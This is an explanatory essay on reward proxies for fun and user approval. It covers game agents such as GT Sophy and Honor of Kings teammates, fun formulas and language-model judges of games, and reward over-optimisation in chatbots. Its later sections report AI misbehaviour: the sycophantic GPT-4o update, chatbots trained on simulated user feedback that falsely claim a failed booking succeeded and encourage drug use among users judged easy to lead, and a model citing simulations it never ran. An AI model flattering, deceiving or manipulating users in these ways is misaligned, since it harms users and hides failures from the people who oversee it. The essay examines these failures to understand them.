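A penalty for any collision had made the early agents timid, but it did not have that effect on the later ones. Sony AI says this was because the later agents drove better near other cars and trained against better-chosen opponents. An example with invented numbers shows how the same penalty could deter a poor driver but not a skilled one. Suppose a successful pass earns 1 point and a collision loses 10. An agent that collides in 20% of its attempts loses an average of 2 points per attempt to collisions, more than a pass is worth, so it should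 stay behind. If it collides in only 2%, it loses an average of 0.2 points and should try to pass.

The agents' racing manners also depended on the opponents they trained against. Agents trained against aggressive cars learned that collisions were likely whenever another car was near, so they kept away. Agents trained only against the game's built-in drivers met too little variety and caused many collisions in later tests. Training against copies of itself also prepared an agent poorly for racing people, because a person may brake slightly earlier than the agent expects. The final agents trained against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier agents, which the researchers selected by hand.

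### The 2021 races and the choice of driver

In each event, four copies of GT Sophy raced as a team against four of the best *Gran Turismo* drivers over three races. Points ranged from 10 for first place to 1 for eighth, and the race at Sarthe counted double. The human team won 86 to 70 in July, and GT Sophy won the October rematch 104 to 52.

The scores don't show that GT Sophy's manners improved. In July its team received two collision infractions and one warning, while the human drivers received one infraction. In October its team received two penalties for excessive contact at Sarthe alone, where the human drivers received one penalty and two warnings. Between the events, the researchers also made the network larger and changed the training, the opponents and some of the rewards, so it's hard to say which change led to the win in the rematch.

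There is better evidence that the collision penalties mattered. When Wurman and colleagues removed parts of them and retrained the agent, it became much more aggressive, and the stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies far too unsportsmanlike.

People also helped choose which agent raced. Training produced thousands of saved policies with slightly different skills. Automatic tests of speed and collisions narrowed these down, and a committee studied the results and watched videos to find policies that were competitive and well behaved. After more races between the remaining policies, test drivers at Polyphony Digital raced against the finalists and reported their impressions.

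The start at Sarthe was especially difficult because all eight cars reached the first tight bends together. The researchers tried many reward variations to find a policy for the start that the test drivers considered acceptable. In the October race, GT Sophy used this policy for the first 2,100 metres and then switched to a slightly more competitive one. Even so, the copy that started in front collided with a human driver in the first set of bends and fell to last place, before recovering to win the race.

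The stewards and test drivers influenced GT Sophy indirectly, by leading the researchers to rewrite the rewards and by helping them choose between finished policies. This gives an agent much less opportunity to exploit a judge's mistakes than if it received the judge's approval as a reward throughout training. Exploitation can still happen, since the policy that makes the best impression may not be the best behaved. Neither account reports that an agent fooled the stewards, or describes a search for such cases. The loopholes they report were in the hand-written rules, and people noticed the resulting behaviour when they raced against the agent.

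### Honor of Kings: what a team-mate adds

In *Honor of Kings*, two teams of five heroes fight to destroy each other's base. Tencent, which makes the game, already had an agent, Wukong, that played at the level of the top 1% of players. But people didn't necessarily enjoy having it on their team, because it could ignore them or compete with them for resources. In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) set out to train a better team-mate.

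In an initial survey, 30 players said what they wanted from a game. A high MVP score, the game's measure of a player's contribution, received the most votes, ahead of winning. The players also wanted to take part in more of the team's fights, have more "highlights" (killing several enemies in quick succession) and collect more resources.

The researchers turned these four goals into a hand-written reward based on what happens to the human player. For example, a kill by the player is worth 1 point, a highlight 2 and a death −1. The reward used the player's success as a proxy for their experience, which was the intended goal. Gao and colleagues say they weren't trying to define or infer people's goals accurately, only to train agents that would help people achieve them.

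The researchers first added this human reward to Wukong's usual rewards and trained the agent with a program that imitates human players. The agent learned to follow its team-mate for the whole game. This helped the team-mate join fights and get highlights, but their team won far fewer games. The researchers attribute this to how the method assigned credit, since the agent could receive the human reward even when its team-mate succeeded without help.

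They therefore defined the human gain of an action a in situation s as

$$\Delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[G^H \mid s,a] - V_0(s)$$

Here G^H is the discounted total of the human reward from that point on, and V₀(s) is the total the player could expect with the original Wukong agents as team-mates. Suppose a player about to enter a fight could expect 10 points with the original agents. If the new agent comes to help and the expected total rises to 13, the gain is 3. If it stays away and the total remains 10, the gain is zero, even though the player is doing well.

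Training then scored each action on how much it helped to win and, with twice the weight, on how far its gain exceeded the average positive gain in that situation. In half of the training games, the agent played only with other agents, to preserve its ability to win. In 10,000 simulated games, the new agent improved the imitation player's results on all four goals, and the agent's own win rate fell only slightly. It followed its team-mate more than Wukong did but less than the first version did.

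It isn't clear that subtracting the baseline caused this. V₀ and the average positive gain depend on the situation but not on the action. As with a potential-based bonus, subtracting them shouldn't in theory change which actions training favours on average, although it may make learning more stable. Gao and colleagues mention filtering out actions that bring no positive gain, which could make a real difference, but they don't test the filter separately. They also compared the two methods using the same weight on the human reward. A smaller weight might have stopped the first agent from constantly following its team-mate.

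### The trial with players

The same 30 people then played 20 matches each, with four agents as team-mates. Half of the players were in the top 1%, and the other half were in the top 30%. They weren't told whether their team-mates were Wukong agents or the new ones. After each match, they rated the agents from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("perfect").

| Measure | Top 1%, with Wukong | Top 1%, with new agent | Top 30%, with Wukong | Top 30%, with new agent |
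|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| Player's MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.1 |
| Player's highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Rating of the gaming experience | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |
| Overall rating of the agents | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

On the gaming experience scale, 3 meant that playing with the agents was about as good as playing with people. Both groups rated the new agent well above 3, even though they won slightly less often and each win added $2 to the $5 they received per match.

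The fall in the win rate may be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with 150 matches for each group with each agent, which would mean that wins fell from 78 to 70 for the stronger players and from 51 to 45 for the others. The differences in the ratings are much larger than their margins of error.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the ratings. The researchers designed the agent's reward around the goals of the same people who rated it, so other players might like it less. They also told everyone that their team-mates would help them achieve their individual goals. Wukong wasn't trained to do this, and players may have marked it down for not giving the help they had been told to expect. Gao and colleagues didn't test the agent that followed its team-mate all game, because it won so rarely, so nobody knows whether people would have enjoyed playing with it.

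The players rated the agents only after training had finished, so the agents couldn't learn to earn high ratings without providing a better game. This makes the ratings a fairly independent check on the hand-written reward, and on this evidence the reward was a reasonable proxy for enjoyment. But Gao and colleagues don't report looking for cases where the human reward rose and enjoyment fell. In one of their examples, the agent leaves a monster for the player to kill, letting the player collect the resource. Someone might enjoy this for 20 matches but get bored with it later, or be disappointed to learn why they had been doing so well.

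## Measuring whether a game is fun

Gao and colleagues wanted to train a better team-mate for *Honor of Kings*, so they scored how one player's match was going. A program that invents games, or adjusts a game's opponents to entertain the player, needs a score for the game as a whole. Some researchers have calculated this score from records of play. Others have predicted people's opinions of the game or prompted a language model to rate it.

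### A formula for interesting ghosts

*Towards Optimizing Entertainment in Computer Games* (Yannakakis and Hallam, 2007) proposed a formula for measuring how interesting predator-and-prey games are to play, and tested it on a version of *Pac-Man*. The player eats pellets in a maze while four ghosts hunt them. The player moves twice as fast as the ghosts and the maze has no dead ends, so the ghosts can catch a good player only by working together. Ghosts that hunt as well as possible kill the player repeatedly, which isn't much fun, so Yannakakis and Hallam wanted ghosts that were interesting to play against.

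They assumed that most of the enjoyment comes from the opponents' behaviour and not from the graphics or the type of game. After watching opponents in several such games, they settled on three features: the game is neither too hard nor too easy, it varies from one game to the next, and the ghosts roam the whole maze. To score a group of ghosts, they recorded 50 games and noted how long the player survived and how often the ghosts visited each cell. The interest score, from 0 to 1, is

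$$I = \frac{T + 2S + 3H}{6}$$

T measures challenge:

$$T = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\text{average survival time}}{\text{longest survival time}}}$$

If the player always lasts equally long, T is zero, whether that means dying at once or hardly ever being in danger.

S measures variety. It compares σ, the standard deviation of the survival times over N games, with an estimate of the largest value it could have:

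$$S = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\max}}, \qquad \sigma_{\max} = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{N}{N-1}}\,(320 - 35)$$

Near-optimal ghosts needed at least 35 steps to kill the player, and a good pellet-eater needed at least 320 to clear the maze. With 50 games, these two values give a σ_max of about 144 steps.

H measures roaming, and is the average over all games of

$$h = \left[-\frac{1}{\log V}\sum_i \frac{v_i}{V}\log\frac{v_i}{V}\right]^4$$

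Here v_i is the number of visits to cell i and V is the total number of visits. If the ghosts visit four cells once each, h is 1. If they visit two cells twice each, the bracket is 0.5 and h, its fourth power, is 0.06, so h falls quickly when the ghosts keep to a few cells.

Yannakakis and Hallam chose the weights and powers by hand. They gave roaming the largest weight because the game becomes unconvincing when ghosts stay in a corner. They also adjusted the weights so that ghosts that move at random would score lowest, near-optimal hunters higher, and "followers", which always chase the player, highest. The followers' high score is therefore partly a result of how the weights were chosen. The table gives averages over games against three computer-controlled players.

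| Ghosts | Behaviour | Killing ability | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers | Always chase the player | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Near-optimal | Close in on the player while keeping apart | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Aggressive (trained) | Hunt the player all over the maze | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random | Move at random | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Blocking (trained) | Wait where the player is easy to trap | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Hybrid (trained) | Mix blocking and chasing, badly | 0.38 | 0.29 |

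The trained ghosts had learned to kill the player and protect the pellets, but those best at killing scored lower for interest than ghosts that moved at random. Yannakakis and Hallam conclude that the best hunters are almost never interesting. But the formula ranks the near-optimal hunters second for interest, which doesn't fit that conclusion very well.

### A dull game with a high score

An invented example shows what the formula leaves out. Before each game, the computer secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the ghosts kill the player at step 35, whatever the player does. If it lands tails, they keep their distance until step 320 and then kill the player. Over 50 games, heads and tails come up 25 times each, and the ghosts patrol evenly enough for H to be 0.65, the lowest value among the aggressive ghosts.

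The average survival time is 177.5 steps and the longest is 320, so T is √(1 − 177.5/320), or 0.67. The survival times are as spread out as they can be, so S is 1. The interest score is

$$I = \frac{0.67 + 2 \times 1 + 3 \times 0.65}{6} \approx 0.77$$

This equals the followers' score, although nothing the player does has any effect. In a closely fought version of the game, a skilful player might last 160 steps in half the games and 200 in the other half. H is then the same, T is 0.32 and S is 0.14, so the score is only 0.42.

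The challenge term, T, can also be high when almost every game is very short. If the ghosts kill the player at step 35 in 49 games and at step 320 in the fiftieth, T is 0.93, because the average game is short compared with the longest one. Yannakakis and Hallam admit that the term doesn't deal properly with very short games, which tend to be frustrating. They left it unchanged because such games were uncommon in their experiments. That is reasonable for describing existing ghosts, but a program searching for high scores could make very short games common.

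They also tested the game on people to find out whether a number like this captures anything useful about human enjoyment. They report that the formula was consistent with players' judgements. They had less success when the ghosts learned during play, and their results suggested that people would need longer games to notice any change in how entertaining the game was.

The learning method did not optimize the formula very strongly either. It favoured ghosts that moved towards the player, and made fewer and smaller changes when the ghosts were already roaming widely. The full interest score could be used to decide when to stop, for example once a game reached 0.7, which the coin-toss game would have done.

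### Learnability and lists of criteria

Another approach, described in *Capturing Player Enjoyment in Computer Games*, treats a game as a learning process that stays entertaining while the opponents present new patterns that the player can recognise and learn. The player finds nothing new if the game is too easy and can't pick up the patterns if it is too hard.

In 2008, Julian Togelius and Jürgen Schmidhuber turned this into a score for automatically generated games. *The evolution of fun* (Sorenson and Pasquier, 2010) explains that a game scores well if a neural network can learn to play it well, because such a game is assumed to contain meaningful patterns. The score needs no human players, so a program can test as many candidate games as it has computing time for.

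A game can be easy to learn without being fun. Suppose a game has 100 doors, and the prize is always behind door 37. A network that starts by guessing finds the prize 1% of the time and soon finds it every time. That is about as much improvement as any game allows, but a person would be bored by the third round. A rule against games that are learned too quickly would help, but networks and people find different things difficult. A network might need thousands of games to learn a pattern that a person sees at once, so a trivial game could look deep.

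Cameron Browne's program Ludi evolved board games and scored each one with a weighted sum of a longer list of criteria. Browne fitted the weights to people's rankings of games. According to Sorenson and Pasquier, Ludi used 57 criteria, taken from psychology, aesthetics and correspondence with game designers. They question how far such an elaborate model would apply elsewhere.

Ludi's best-known game is Yavalath. Players try to get four pieces in a row but lose if they make three in a row first. A player can therefore threaten to make four where the opponent's only block completes a losing three. The rules fit in one sentence and have a consequence that few people would expect, so the criteria evidently identified at least one good game.

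A weighted sum lets strength in some areas make up for failure in another. If all 57 criteria counted equally, a game could score zero for meaningful choices and full marks on the other 56 criteria, for a total of 98%. A designer could multiply the criteria together instead, so that a zero on any of them would make the total zero, but one badly measured criterion could then give a good game a very low score. Fitting the weights to people's rankings has limits too, because many sets of weights may reproduce the same rankings but rank a new game differently.

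In *Computational Intelligence-Based Search of Entertaining Rules in the Space of Predator/Prey Games*, Halim, Baig and colleagues similarly used entertainment metrics to guide an evolutionary search that began with randomly generated games. Flaws in the metrics matter more in such a search than they would in ranking a few games.

Yannakakis and Hallam mention later work of their own in which neural networks estimated players' satisfaction better than a hand-designed formula did. The networks were given measures of a game's challenge and curiosity, along with data on players' preferences.

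### What people expect before they play

People often decide whether a game looks fun before playing it. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied these first impressions using 121 two-player games, nearly all of them new to the participants. All are variants of noughts and crosses, in which players take turns placing pieces on a grid. Some have a larger board or require a longer row to win. In others, making a row loses the game, or only one player can win with a diagonal row.

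One group of 238 people judged how each game was likely to end, and another group of 246 judged how fun it would be. About 20 people answered each question for each game, and a typical participant rated around ten games. Participants saw the rules and an empty board but did not play before answering.

For the first question, participants estimated the chance of a draw and the first player's chance of winning if there was no draw. The researchers combined these into a payoff, which is the first player's chance of winning minus their chance of losing. If someone expects half the games to be drawn and the first player to win 60% of the rest, the first player wins 30% of all games and loses 20%, so the payoff is 0.1. A payoff near zero means that neither player has an advantage, but such a game may still be tedious, because the payoff is also zero when every game ends in a draw.

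Participants rated fun from 0 to 100, where 100 meant the most fun game of this kind, and could define "fun" however they liked. The highest-rated game used a five-by-five board on which the first player to make three in a row loses. Games on ten-by-ten boards were often rated highly too, but many scored below average, so board size alone explains little.

Collins and colleagues measured agreement with R², the share of the variation in one set of average ratings that another set accounts for. To see how well people agreed, they repeatedly split the participants in half and compared the two halves' average ratings. R² was 0.82 for payoff and 0.60 for fun. Each average covered about ten people, so any two individuals would agree less closely.

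The researchers explain the judgements with a simulated player called the Intuitive Gamer. It looks only one move ahead, scores each move by how much the move helps the player's own row or blocks the opponent's, and chooses partly at random. To judge a game, it plays about six quick games against itself. The researchers compared it with players that move at random or search much further ahead. The last column of the table covers the 78 games for which they could estimate the result of perfect play.

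| Simulated player | Agreement with people's payoffs (R²) | Agreement with perfect play (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Intuitive Gamer | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Expert Gamer, searching about five moves ahead | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Monte Carlo tree search, a much heavier method | 0.60 | 0.89 |

The stronger players' payoff estimates were more accurate but matched people's estimates less closely. The Intuitive Gamer predicted people's estimates almost as well as one half of the participants' estimates predicted the other half's.

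To estimate how fun a game is, Collins and colleagues took three measurements from the Intuitive Gamer's games. Balance is high when both players have an equal chance of winning and draws are rare. The reward for thinking is the advantage of playing sensibly over playing at random. The third measurement is length, with longer games being more fun up to a point and less fun beyond it. A weighted combination of the three had an R² of 0.57 with people's ratings, close to the 0.60 between the two halves of the participants. The researchers fitted the weights to those same ratings, although a separate test indicated that the result didn't depend on which games they used.

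The same measurements predicted fun less well when they came from the Expert Gamer. That makes sense if the people judging the games have only read the rules, but it also means that the formula reproduces beginners' mistakes. For example, one game is noughts and crosses in which the first player places two pieces on the opening move. The first player can always win by taking the centre and a corner, because the opponent has to block at the opposite corner and the first player can then take another corner, which creates two threats at once. Participants estimated the payoff at only 0.54 instead of 1. Someone who expects a reasonable contest may be disappointed after a game or two.

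### Language models as judges

*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave language models almost the same instructions as the participants. Each model answered 20 times per game, to match the roughly 20 people who judged each game. Some models answered directly or after a short explanation. Others were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

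On fairness, the models that weren't trained to reason gave answers closer to one another's than to people's. The reasoning models matched people better, and the best of them, OpenAI's o3, came close to the 0.82 agreement between people. GPT-5, a newer model, was closer to perfect play than o3 (an R² of 0.82 against 0.71) but further from people. People's own R² with perfect play was 0.62. When the researchers asked for optimal instead of reasonable play, o3 came about as close to perfect play as GPT-5. GPT-5 was harder to steer the other way, towards a beginner's view.

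Changing how much a model reasoned could reverse its judgment of a game. In one game, players try to get three in a row on a five-by-five board, but the first player can win only on a diagonal. GPT-5's average estimate of the first player's payoff was −0.63 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.00 at its highest. The participants' average estimate was 0.12.

The results for fun were less consistent. Reasoning models generally matched people better than other models did, but newer models were not reliably better than older ones, and more reasoning time made little difference. The models mostly mentioned the same considerations. In an automatic analysis of their written reasoning, every model discussed challenge and strategy in at least 95% of its answers, while the share of answers mentioning length ranged from 53% for Llama 3.1 to 91% for DeepSeek R1. Even so, the models gave very different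 ratings, perhaps because they measured or weighted the considerations differently.

They also reached their ratings differently from the Intuitive Gamer. When judging fun, DeepSeek R1 compared the game with others in 98.5% of its answers but played through any moves in 10.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro played through moves in 40.9%. Comparison with a familiar game can mislead. DeepSeek R1 gave a game of four in a row on a four-by-nine board 38 out of 100, which Collins and colleagues present as an underestimate. It treated the columns as stacks, as in Connect 4, although this game lets players use any empty cell. In its final answer, it also cited "simulations" in which the first player won about 75% of the time, but it had not run any.

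In another case, only the second player could win on a diagonal. DeepSeek R1 noted that this might make up for the advantage of going first, in which case the game could be fun. But it assumed without checking that the game was unbalanced, and rated it 30.

People disagreed about some of the games, and their ratings of one fell into two separate groups. A model could match the average rating of such a game without matching anyone's opinion, so the researchers also compared the full spread of answers, for example on a ten-by-ten game in which four in a row wins and the second player begins with two pieces. None of the models reproduced the pattern of people's payoff judgements, so collecting twenty answers from one model does not replace asking twenty people with different tastes.

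### Searching for games that a judge rates highly

All of these comparisons used games that people had chosen. A generator would instead produce many games and keep the highest-rated ones, which is a much harder test for the judge.

If a judge's mistakes were only random, this might not matter much. Suppose its ratings have an R² of 0.57 with people's, and both follow a bell curve. A game it rates three standard deviations above average would then be about 2.3 standard deviations above average in people's ratings. The judge would have overrated the game, but it would still be unusually good.

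A rare but systematic mistake is more dangerous. Suppose 1 generated game in 10,000 has a flaw that earns it a higher rating than any good game. A sample of 121 games has about a 1.2% chance of including one, so comparing the judge's ratings with people's would almost certainly miss the problem. A search through a million games would find about 100 of them, and the top-rated game would be one of these. Good agreement on ordinary games is therefore weak evidence that a judge will stay reliable when a search optimises for its ratings.

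Such a flaw is easy to invent for the formula based on balance, thinking and length. In one possible game, each piece must touch the previous one, and anyone who breaks this rule loses. If both players follow it for 20 moves, a coin toss decides the winner. Two sensible players have equal chances and never draw, so the game is balanced. A player who moves at random breaks the rule almost immediately, so the reward for thinking is high. The designer can replace 20 with whatever length scores best. None of the 121 games includes a coin toss, so their ratings could not have provided evidence for giving this game a lower score.

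A language model would probably rate the coin-toss game as pointless, and this broader knowledge is the main reason to use one. *OMNI* (2023), by Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune, uses one to help choose tasks for an agent to practise. It first looks for tasks on which the agent is improving. This is close to Togelius and Schmidhuber's idea and has a similar weakness, since endless small variations on a familiar task can all be learnable. *OMNI* therefore uses a language model to pick out the tasks that are interestingly different from those the agent can already do. A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), also uses language models to write the code for new tasks, so the range of possible tasks is not fixed in advance.

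In *OMNI*, the language model's judgments affect which tasks the agent trains on but not its reward for each task, so the agent has little opportunity to exploit the judge. A task generator trained on the judge's approval would have more opportunity, because it could learn to write novel-sounding descriptions of tasks that play much the same. This would be harder if the judge watched the task being played instead of reading a description.

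Klissarov and colleagues rewarded their NetHack agents according to a language model's preferences. The model, Llama 2, judged the game's messages without seeing the gameplay that produced them, and in some versions a message asking for a direction earned one of the highest rewards. A model that rates games from their rules would likewise judge them without seeing what happens when somebody plays them.

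### Expected fun, reported fun, playing time and regret

Participants in Collins and colleagues' study rated how much fun they expected games to be. The researchers point out that earlier work mostly asked what makes people experience a game as fun, and that their formula leaves out some of the factors that work found, such as social connection and immersion. Expectations matter commercially because they affect whether anyone tries a game, but they can be wrong.

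Expected fun seems to affect behaviour once a game is under way. In a separate experiment, 302 people played 1,808 matches and could offer their opponent a draw at any time. They made 142 offers, and their opponents refused 59. Refusals depended mainly on how promising the position was, but players were also somewhat more willing to continue games that people judged to be fun. This analysis was exploratory and covered a small number of decisions.

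Ratings given after play, like those the *Honor of Kings* players gave after each match, come closer to the experience itself. But they still depend on when someone asks, and a player who has just won may give a higher rating than one who has just lost. Physical measurements don't require asking players anything. Yannakakis and Hallam cite an experiment on physical playground games in which children's average heart rate was related to how entertaining they found the play. But heart rate also rises with exercise and anxiety, so a program rewarded for raising it could learn to make children run or to frighten them.

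Playing time is the easiest of these to collect because the game can record it automatically. But it includes time people spend waiting, repeating chores for a prize or trying to win back what they lost. Regret appears later, if at all, and can contradict the other measures. Someone might expect little from a game, love the first evening, play for 300 hours and then wish they had stopped after 50. Each measure can also rise without the game getting any better, as these invented examples show.

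| Measure | When it is available | A way to raise it without improving the game |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fun | Before play | Write rules that hide a forced win for the first player |
| Fun reported after play | At the end of a match | Let the player win just before asking |
| Playing time | During play | Slow down each match, or punish players for leaving |
| Lack of regret | Weeks or months later | Ask only the people who are still playing |

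Collins and colleagues warn that models that better predict what people find engaging could help designers make harmfully addictive games. A judge trained on playing time would rate the game higher for the 250 hours that the player came to regret, while one trained on ratings from the first evening would not count those hours.

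## Chatbots trained on users' approval

None of the game agents described so far trained for long on players' own reports of enjoyment. Chatbot companies have trained much more extensively on user feedback. They can collect millions of ratings and see which users return, and some have published the results of optimising for these measures. Many people chat with these programs for entertainment, and a chatbot rewarded when users like its replies has much the same objective as a game agent rewarded for being fun.

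### The over-optimisation curve

When researchers froze their reward models in Atari, the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the same effect in language models. Collecting enough human judgements to plot it would have cost too much, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. They used it to label the better answer in each pair, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and used the gold model to check whether the language model's answers actually improved.

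They plotted the gold score against how far the language model had moved from its starting point, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become since the start of training. A divergence of 20 means that a typical answer is about 500 million times as likely as before. An answer of 200 tokens reaches that figure if each token becomes about 10% more likely.

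Let d be the square root of the divergence. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score, which starts at zero, closely followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α and β are constants fitted to the results, and a larger β makes the score turn down sooner. At the peak the slope, α − β log d − β, is zero, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

The score returns to zero at e^(α/β), which is always about 2.7 times as far out as the peak. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.4. The researchers scaled the gold scores so that one point is one standard deviation.

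| Distance d | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 (peak) | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.79 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

The small reward model's own score keeps rising all the way down this table.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, because random errors that follow a bell curve would make the real gains smaller but wouldn't reverse them. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better because this was true of every answer in its training data.

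The gold model is only a model of people's choices. The researchers note that their curve leaves out any gap between those choices and what people want, and they mention the robot hand that only appeared to hold a ball.

Later experiments have mostly supported the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

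Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the number of comparisons limits what training can achieve. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence allowed, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which supports about twice the divergence but raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%. Collecting more comparisons therefore helps, but each further gain takes far more of them.

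### A companion chatbot selected for engagement

Chai is an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* how the company behind Chai tried to keep users coming back. They assumed that people who enjoy a chatbot's replies will talk to it for longer and return more often, so they trained reward models on users' behaviour instead of paying people to compare replies.

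One reward model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for a new one, and a third whether both would happen. The chatbot wrote four replies each time and sent the one with the highest predicted reward. The company tested each version on a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared it with the same chatbot without a reward model.

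| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The changes in the last column are relative, so a 30% increase could mean that 13% of users returned instead of 10%. Each has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. Selecting for longer conversations lengthened them most but brought back the fewest users of the three methods. Perhaps people kept typing because some replies were confusing or annoying, whereas someone who asks for a new reply is clearly dissatisfied with the old one.

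Data from other chatbots also cast doubt on whether longer conversations are better. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports that the users of Microsoft's chatbot Zo who had the longest sessions had fewer sessions. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020) reports that users' ratings of another social chatbot rose with the number of turns and then fell, possibly because the chatbot ran out of new things to talk about. These are only correlations, but Chai's experiment assigned people to different versions and found a similar divergence.

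Chai also asked for star ratings on a small share of replies. About 84% of the rated replies received the maximum of four stars, so the top rating did little to identify the replies people especially liked. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get four stars made no clear difference to conversation length, but one that predicted whether it would get at least three increased length by about 10%, which suggests that the second model helped mainly by avoiding bad replies.

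This experiment optimised only lightly against the reward model. Choosing the best of n replies gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for four replies. Gao, Schulman and Hilton selected from up to 60,000 answers, where the divergence is about 10. Chai's results therefore show that light selection on users' behaviour can bring more people back, but they don't show what would happen if the company trained the chatbot on the same reward for a long time. Returning to an app is also weak evidence of enjoyment, for the same reasons that playing time is in a game.

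### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model flatter users. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model praised almost any idea, including impractical and harmful ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

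OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

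An extra signal from users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings can make a flattering answer beat an honest one, even if the main signal doesn't change. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. The honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.58 if the main signal has 80% of the weight, but the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65 if the two signals have equal weight.

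Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery either. The company decided to release the new version based on the users' reaction, and later called that the wrong decision.

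It finished releasing the update on 25 April. Late on the 27th it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on the 28th it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The trial with users could hardly have caught the problem, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the model had trained on. People apparently did like the replies when they rated them, and OpenAI does not describe a reward model that wrongly predicted what they would like. OpenAI's first post about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

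OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures for the weights, the ratings or the frequency of flattery, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the new signal rather than the other changes.

### Simulated users who reward harm

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on users' ratings until the ratings stopped improving. Doing this with real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful, so other language models played the users. The chatbots started as a version of Llama 3 that already had safety training. They talked to the simulated users over several rounds, and after each round the researchers trained them to give more replies like the highest-rated ones and fewer like the lowest-rated ones.

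In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The person rewarding the robot hand also couldn't see whether it had done its task.

In another setting, users told the chatbot about something harmful they wanted to do, such as using drugs, and gave it good ratings for encouraging them, so it learned to do that. The researchers thought it unrealistic that every user would reward this, so they reduced the share who did. The users' background descriptions included hints about who was easily led and who made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to those users and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

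An example with invented numbers shows how this follows from the reward. Suppose harmful encouragement raises the average rating by 0.5 among the 2% and lowers it by 0.5 among everyone else. Encouraging all users would change the overall average by 0.02 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 0.5 = −0.48, while encouraging only the 2% would raise it by 0.01. That gain is tiny, but other users' ratings don't fall, so nothing in the reward would lead training to remove the behaviour.

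Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change in the chatbot's behavior. When 2% of users were open to manipulation, the chatbot scored the same on these tests after training as before. An average satisfaction score would not reveal the change either, and might rise slightly.

Williams and colleagues built their simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward it. But the targeting requires only that a few people do and that the chatbot can identify them. The researchers note that paid raters are harder to exploit this way, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it. A game that adapts to each player could target people as the chatbot does, since it has a record of how each player behaves.

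### Stories written to please a judge

Since 2025, many researchers have trained language models to write stories and other creative texts using a model's opinion as the reward. Like fun, good writing has no answer key. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the score from such a judge as a sum:

$$\text{judge's score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

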